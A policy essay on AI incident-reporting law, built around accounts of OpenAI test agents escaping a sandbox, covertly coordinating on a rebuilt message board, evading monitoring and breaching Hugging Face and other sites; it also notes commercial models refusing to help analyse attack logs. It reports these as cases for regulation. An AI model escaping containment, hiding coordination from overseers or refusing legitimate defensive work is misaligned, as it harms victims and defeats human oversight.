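Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft called the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have pre-empted certain state laws on AI development for three years. In exchange, it would have created a federal version of the states' systems, with incident reporting and independent verification organisations under the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre would have received $100 million a year, according to the research institute LawAI.

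The plan to pre-empt state laws drew heavy criticism, and the FRONTIER Act grew out of that draft, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. The bill would require developers to report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. SB 53 contains no such power. However, the July version's bar on new state duties would probably block most of what Newsom's advisers proposed.

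In June, OpenAI proposed what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write the laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then pre-empt the states, as described in the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Developers would deal with one regulator instead of three. If Congress copied Illinois's law faithfully, the annual audit would become mandatory nationwide. But the states would lose their ability to respond to the next incident, and so far they have changed their laws much faster than Congress.

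All three state laws provide a way to avoid duplicating federal rules. Cal OES may recognise federal incident-reporting rules that are equivalent to California's or stricter, and developers can then choose to follow those instead. New York's law has a similar provision. Illinois must recognise equivalent federal rules, and its provision also covers audits and the reduction of catastrophic risks, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Cal OES can recognise federal guidance documents as well as laws, and a developer that opts in to one and then departs from it violates SB 53. California could therefore enforce guidance that the federal government treats as voluntary.

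SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal body. If a defence contract required Larkspur to keep certain test results secret, Larkspur wouldn't have to summarise them.

No federal law requiring testing or reporting had passed by late November. Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* lists several bipartisan proposals, including independent audits and evaluations before release, none of which had become law. The administration relies on voluntary measures, chiefly its cybersecurity evaluations and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September.

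Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the accord. According to NPR, they pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on assessing safety practices. A company could meet the pledge on outside auditors by paying an accountancy firm to review its procedures, without letting anyone test its models adversarially.

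The accord does not change state law, because a voluntary pledge can't pre-empt a statute. State law may even give the accord some force. If a large developer falsely claimed that an independent evaluator had checked its protections against catastrophic risk, it would break no federal rule in the accord, but it would probably have made a materially false statement under SB 53.

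## The OpenAI–Hugging Face breach under the reporting laws

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. Nobody had told the agents to attack a real company, so the breach is close to what legislators feared when they wrote about losing control of AI. But it killed or injured no one, and it began during a test, partly with a model OpenAI had never released. Those facts make it a borderline case under the reporting laws in both Europe and the United States.

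### From the test to the disclosure

OpenAI was measuring how well several models could exploit software flaws. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) explains that OpenAI had turned off the classifiers that block hacking requests in its products and confined the agents to a sandbox, a sealed environment without internet access. The incident began on 9 July, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. The agents found a way onto the internet and, over the following weekend, spread through parts of Hugging Face's internal network.

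In its August 2026 investigation, METR counted about 1,200 agents. They were supposed to work in isolation but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Arnold and Llerena write that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test, but METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring software worked.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the attacker reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by its services. The company found no tampering with public models or datasets but was still checking whether the attacker had reached customers' data. It rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the credentials and informed the police.

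Hugging Face could tell from its log of more than 17,000 events that an autonomous AI system had carried out the attack, but not which model the system used. Its staff first tried to analyse the log with commercial frontier models, but the models' safeguards blocked the work because the log contained real attack commands. The staff then used an open-weight model on their own computers.

OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. It went public the next day. On 29 July, OpenAI (2026) said that the security firm CrowdStrike was helping to check its account of the damage, and that METR and Redwood Research were assessing the models' behaviour. Hugging Face published a 23-page report at about the same time, with contributions from OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026).

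OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (26 August 2026) attributes the breach mainly to an internal-only research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. It also discloses that the agents compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. The guardrails in OpenAI's products would have recognised the attack as unsafe, according to its technical report.

OpenAI had a warning before the attack. Küsters's *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* summarises a talk that two OpenAI employees gave at a security conference on 5 August. OpenAI had found the agents' message board, reset it and closed the gaps that made it possible. A model that was still running rebuilt the board within two days, and the agents resumed sharing their methods and eventually reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's monitoring had missed the agents' coordination for roughly two months, until unusually heavy traffic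 caused an outage that drew attention to it.

### Was the breach reportable in the EU?

Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be. The claim that the breach was reportable is harder to establish than it sounds.

None of the four harms in Article 3(49) fits well. Nobody died, and a website for AI models is not critical infrastructure in the way a power station is. Hugging Face had to rebuild some of its machines, but that is a much smaller property loss than a destroyed electrical transformer. An infringement of rights is the most likely fit because the agents may have reached personal data, but Hugging Face had not established that when it announced the breach.

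The Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, offers an easier route. It sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), the Commission's guidelines also describe such breaches as serious incidents, though the guidelines are not binding. A signatory could still argue from the Code's glossary that a breach counts only if it leads to one of the four harms.

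The reporting duty may also depend on which model was responsible. Article 55 applies to providers of models on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model that was mainly responsible. Küsters therefore thinks the breach probably falls outside the duty. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and the European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, points out that Sol was already available in Europe. The Code covers any "involvement" of a signatory's model, so Sol doesn't need to have been mainly responsible.

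The most difficult question is whether the Act covers the test at all. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development until a model is on the market or in service. The exemption doesn't extend to real-world testing, and MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies to a model that escapes a supposedly contained test. OpenAI's evaluation probably doesn't count as a real-world test, because the Act defines such tests as ones a company deliberately runs outside a laboratory to gather data, and OpenAI meant its agents to stay in the sandbox.

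The Commission looks at the effects instead. One official said that it would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act becomes applicable once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act, disagree. They argue that the current rules do not apply to the testing phase and leave Europeans unprotected, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*

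The Commission's reading makes sense up to a point, since a company shouldn't be able to claim a research exemption after the model it was researching has attacked someone else. But if the Act begins to apply only when the model escapes, it can't require precautions beforehand, only a report afterwards. That limit matters because the formal proceedings that Bloomberg's sources expect would concern OpenAI's risk assessment before the escape. The Commission's case would be stronger for Sol, a model already on the market, than for the unreleased one.

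OpenAI probably had to report the breach, because it had signed the Code and one of the models involved was on sale. Without those two facts, the case for a duty to report would be very weak. If a developer that hadn't signed the Code lost control of an unreleased model during testing, and the model broke into ten companies, the developer could still reasonably argue that it didn't have to report anything to the AI Office.

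### What the Commission received

On 31 July, Commission officials told reporters that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed them of their models' break-ins before going public, according to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. That means OpenAI informed the Commission by 21 July, a day after discovering the break-in and well within the Code's five-day deadline.

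Unlike an early briefing, an incident report includes a chain of events and a list of corrective measures. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the breach under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, but the notification date is not public. The Commission later sent requests for information because it found what the two companies had volunteered insufficient, Hardwareluxx reports.

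### California's threshold

California's government appears to think that SB 53 does not cover the breach. Governor Newsom's review of the law was to include whether to add such attacks to the definition, which would be unnecessary if the definition already covered them.

The statute mostly supports that view. Three of its four kinds of critical safety incident require death, injury or a catastrophe. OpenAI did lose control of its models in any ordinary sense, but this hurt nobody.

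That leaves the fourth kind of incident, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena find every element uncertain. The element about the test is the easiest to meet, because OpenAI's evaluation was meant to measure hacking skill in a controlled environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company.

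Deception is more doubtful, since the statute requires deception of the developer, in this case OpenAI. The agents rebuilt their message board after OpenAI reset it, which got around a control but did not necessarily deceive anyone. Hugging Face found decoys among the agents' actions, but decoys on its network would have misled Hugging Face. Küsters' summary of the conference talk also suggests that concealment was not the main problem. Some of the agents' written reasoning seems to have acknowledged that their actions were illegitimate, but OpenAI failed to pick this out from the enormous volume of other reasoning.

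Arnold and Llerena consider the last element the hardest to meet, because the breach caused limited monetary harm and was far less severe than an event that kills 50 people or costs a billion dollars. The state could answer that an attack on a company by hundreds of agents acting without human direction is a small version of the catastrophe the law describes. That argument is fair, but a developer could reject it in good faith.

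Arnold and Llerena's broader criticism is that a company can't tell whether a model deceived it, or whether the risk has risen, until it has investigated. Reports are supposed to produce that information, so it makes little sense for the duty to report to depend on already having it.

California's SB 53 could have applied even though the model was unreleased. Its reporting form includes a question about internal use, so the Legislature evidently expected some incidents to occur before release. But the state would have learned little even from a compulsory report, because OpenAI could have filled in most of the short form from its public statement.

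### New York and Illinois

Neither New York's RAISE Act nor Illinois's SB 315 was in force in July 2026. Both would have given OpenAI 72 hours to report a critical safety incident instead of California's 15 days, but Arnold and Llerena find that they define such an incident exactly as California does. OpenAI therefore probably wouldn't have had to report the breach under either law.

| Rule | Did it cover the breach? | Deadline, counted from 20 July |
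|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Probably, for a signatory | 25 July |
| Article 55 without the Code | Doubtful | "Without undue delay" |
| California, SB 53 | Probably not | 4 August |
| New York, RAISE Act | Not yet in force; probably not | 23 July |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Not yet in force; probably not | 23 July |

Under Illinois law, the 72-hour reporting period might have begun before 20 July, because it runs from reasonable belief rather than discovery. OpenAI knew that its agents had been sharing ways around its controls, and from 16 July it could read about an attack by an unidentified swarm of AI agents. An official might have asked why OpenAI took four more days to connect the two.

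China's rules require the operator of a damaged network to report the incident. Both Hugging Face and OpenAI would have been such operators, since the agents got into both companies' systems, but each would have had to report only if the damage reached one of the listed thresholds.

### DseWiki and RubyGems

Two other episodes with OpenAI's agents caused less damage and are harder to classify. In the first, agents took over DseWiki, a German wiki for software developers. Four researchers counted 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color. Other coverage gives a figure of about 18,000 posts. The agents mostly stored results and left links and hints for later agents. In some cases they also tried to bypass their own restrictions and exploit security flaws in the site.

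Those attempts bring the wiki closer to the Code's category of cybersecurity breaches than it would be if the agents had only written to each other. But an attempt to exploit a flaw is not yet a breach, and *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) finds that none of the four harms in the Act clearly applies.

It is unclear whether OpenAI reported the wiki. TNW, relying on Reuters, reported on 7 September that it had, but Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face breach and not the wiki. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier, asked about the wiki, confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. The remarks ABC Color quotes don't identify the incident, so he may have meant the Hugging Face report. The Commission could settle this by giving the report's date and subject, neither of which would reveal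 a trade secret.

If OpenAI did report the wiki, it went further than the law clearly required. Hennis suggests why a company might do so. Under the Code, a signatory's report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and OpenAI had just called for better disclosure across the industry, so a narrow reading of its duties would have looked bad.

The second episode involved RubyGems, an online registry of software packages. Independent researchers reported in September that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and tried to exploit a recently discovered flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the alleged attempts. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the episode but had received no formal report.

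In both cases, outsiders made the discovery public. As Hennis points out, the Code lists monitoring public forums and software repositories among the methods signatories may use after release. Such monitoring might have detected both episodes, but signatories can choose other methods.

### The Australian Medicare portal

In August 2026, OpenAI learned that one of its agents had breached a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to Fischer and Presta, it told the Australian government about a month later, in September, by emailing a general public inbox. OpenAI has since apologised and conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation.

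None of the laws in the table would clearly have sped this up. The breach apparently injured nobody, so SB 53 would not apply. In the EU, the Commission's test for incidents that begin in testing is whether they affect the European market, and OpenAI could argue that an attack on an Australian agency doesn't. The Code's five-day deadline might still have covered the breach, since it has no explicit limit to European victims, but the report would have gone to Brussels.

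Neither the Code's reporting commitment nor SB 53 requires a developer to notify any organisation its model attacks. This is a serious omission and would be easy to fix. A victim that hears within three days can replace its passwords and save its logs before its systems overwrite them. A developer could send that first notice without knowing the cause, but would need to send it to someone responsible for security and follow up if nobody replied.

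Google was similarly slow to disclose that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's tests. Fischer and Presta report that Google took nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

### California's lawsuit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he alleges that OpenAI failed to secure and monitor its tests, creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. Neither claim requires proof that OpenAI missed a reporting deadline.

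The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how unsafe its products were, and CBS News reports that the company had assured the public that the tests ran under strict controls and constant oversight. A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers a considerable number of people, such as fumes from a factory. The public nuisance claim may be harder to win because the best-known victim is a single company, which may be why the complaint also raises possible attacks on power grids, hospitals and banks.

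In its complaint, California says OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. OpenAI had publicly disclosed fewer incidents, and outside researchers had found fewer. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

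The 80 incidents probably vary widely. One is the Hugging Face attack, but another might be an agent opening a web page it had no permission to visit. The number is better evidence of the limits of reporting laws than of the size of the danger. If most of the incidents hurt nobody, SB 53 didn't require OpenAI to report them, and the state had to open an investigation to learn how many there were.

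OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He also said that the company has made an extensive and transparent effort since the breach to understand and address misaligned behaviour, and will continue to engage with the Attorney General's office. NPR reports that Anthropic and Meta have both said their systems hacked into places they shouldn't have. But a common problem can still result from carelessness, and OpenAI has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

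The state is asking the court to stop the alleged practices and to order OpenAI to pay damages. An injunction would probably matter more than the money, because it could require OpenAI to change how it contains and monitors its tests, which is more than SB 53's penalties could achieve. The Unfair Competition Law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so if a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the total would be at most $200,000.

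The case so far consists of allegations. A defendant in a California civil suit usually has 30 days after receiving the complaint to respond, so OpenAI's formal answer was not due before mid-December.

Criminal law offers little alternative. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that someone intentionally gained access without authorisation, as Fischer and Presta note, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have intended the attack. The EU has shelved plans for rules that would have made it easier to hold AI companies liable for harm their products cause.

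### Extending the rules to tests

Arnold and Llerena want transparency laws to focus less on model releases and more on what companies do with models the public never sees. Developers use their most capable models internally before releasing them, often with fewer safeguards than customers get. If the gap between internal and public models grows, laws that apply only from release will miss more of the danger. Küsters more modestly wants the Commission to use the Code, guidance on Article 55 or a separate procedure to clarify how companies should report serious incidents from pre-release testing.

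One objection is that such rules would burden research, which the AI Act deliberately leaves alone. Another is that they might discourage testing. A company that must report every bad result could run fewer tests, or gentler ones, and then release a model with faults it hasn't found. Arnold and Llerena recognise a version of this problem. A company has a reason to skip risk assessments if a reporting duty applies only to those assessments and the law sets no minimum standard for them.

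A reporting rule could avoid most of these problems if it depended on which systems the model reached instead of what the test found. Suppose Larkspur discovers that Finch 4, still in development, can break into a simulated bank in nine attempts out of ten. Larkspur would treat that as a research result and cover it in its ordinary risk assessment. If Finch 4 reached a real bank's network, Larkspur would have to report it within days, even if the model did no damage. The Commission already reads the AI Act in roughly this way, but legislators should write the rule into the text because a court might disagree.

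Such a rule also avoids arguments about whether a model "deceived" anyone or whether its developer "lost control". Arnold and Llerena think deception and loss of control should be sufficient but not necessary reasons to report. Engineers can usually tell from network records whether an agent contacted a system it had no permission to use, long before anyone understands why.

### Near misses

Signatories of the Code already need some way to track near misses, because their risk assessments must take them into account, but it is still an open question whether they should have to report near misses to anyone else.

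The 2026 figures suggest that escapes from tests are rare enough for the AI Office to handle reports of them, although the usual objection is that there would be too many. The office has around 125 staff, according to AFP's report in The New Indian Express, and Benifei considers that far too few for the risks. Anthropic checked more than 140,000 evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems, according to Hardwareluxx, or about one in 47,000. Even if ten developers each had 80 losses of control a year, the AI Office would receive about 15 reports a week.

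OpenAI knew about the message board before the attack on Hugging Face, so a near-miss rule requiring an immediate report might have alerted a regulator before it happened. But the agents rebuilt the board within two days, and an official who read the report on the second day probably wouldn't have prevented the attack.

The report would have been more useful to other developers. Anthropic's breaches dated back to April, and it apparently reviewed its old tests only because of the Hugging Face attack. An anonymous warning in June that agents could escape poorly isolated test environments might have led several companies to check theirs a month earlier. Arnold and Llerena want governments to alert companies that share a vulnerability, and they criticise state laws that keep reports about internal models within one agency. They suggest that a company could file a simple notice first and a full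 report after the emergency, and that less serious events could be combined into anonymous periodic summaries.

A harder objection is that reports create evidence against the companies that file them. California's complaint draws partly on incidents that OpenAI disclosed voluntarily, according to NPR. The state is entitled to use them, but doing so gives other AI companies a reason not to disclose their own. A near-miss rule therefore needs some protection for companies that report promptly and completely. It could bar regulators from fining a company based on its report alone but let them act on evidence they find elsewhere.

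### An independent investigator

According to Arnold and Llerena, OpenAI's first statement left open how hard the sandbox was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long the attack went on before OpenAI detected it, and whether anything similar had happened before. Most of the later answers came from OpenAI or reviewers it had invited. Küsters makes the same complaint and warns that the next such case may become public only if a laboratory chooses to disclose it.

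He points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents involving test flights as well as certified aircraft. By contrast, a dispute over Article 2(8) could delay an investigation into an unreleased AI model for months.

Aviation law also partly addresses the evidence problem. In the US, litigants in civil damages suits cannot use the reports of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes. Victims can still sue using the underlying facts, but witnesses have less reason to fear that the Board's conclusions will decide the case. Under the same rule, a body that investigates AI incidents could publish a frank account of the Hugging Face breach while California pursued its lawsuit with its own evidence.

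There are good arguments against creating such a body now. A few incidents a year may not justify a permanent staff, and the people best qualified to join it already work for developers or for the small group of evaluators who depend on developers for access. Investigators might also duplicate the work of police and regulators. A detailed public report could teach others how to repeat an attack. And no single country would have authority over an American model that attacked a German wiki and an Australian government portal.

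The argument about staff is the weakest, since a body could start with ten people and bring in specialists for each case, as the Commission can already do for its own evaluations. The objection that incidents involve several countries is more serious, but aviation handles this by treaty, and an agreement between the EU, the United States and a few others would cover most frontier developers outside China. Until then, a national investigator could at least examine companies based in its own country, which is the United States for most of the known incidents.

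The investigator most needs the power to preserve evidence, because the evidence of an AI incident consists mostly of logs on the developer's own computers. METR and Redwood received fuller transcripts only after noticing gaps in the data. An investigator should be able to order a company to keep every relevant log and a copy of the model from the day it reports an incident. It would also need a capable AI model on its own machines to read those logs, because commercial models might refuse to help, as they did for Hugging Face.
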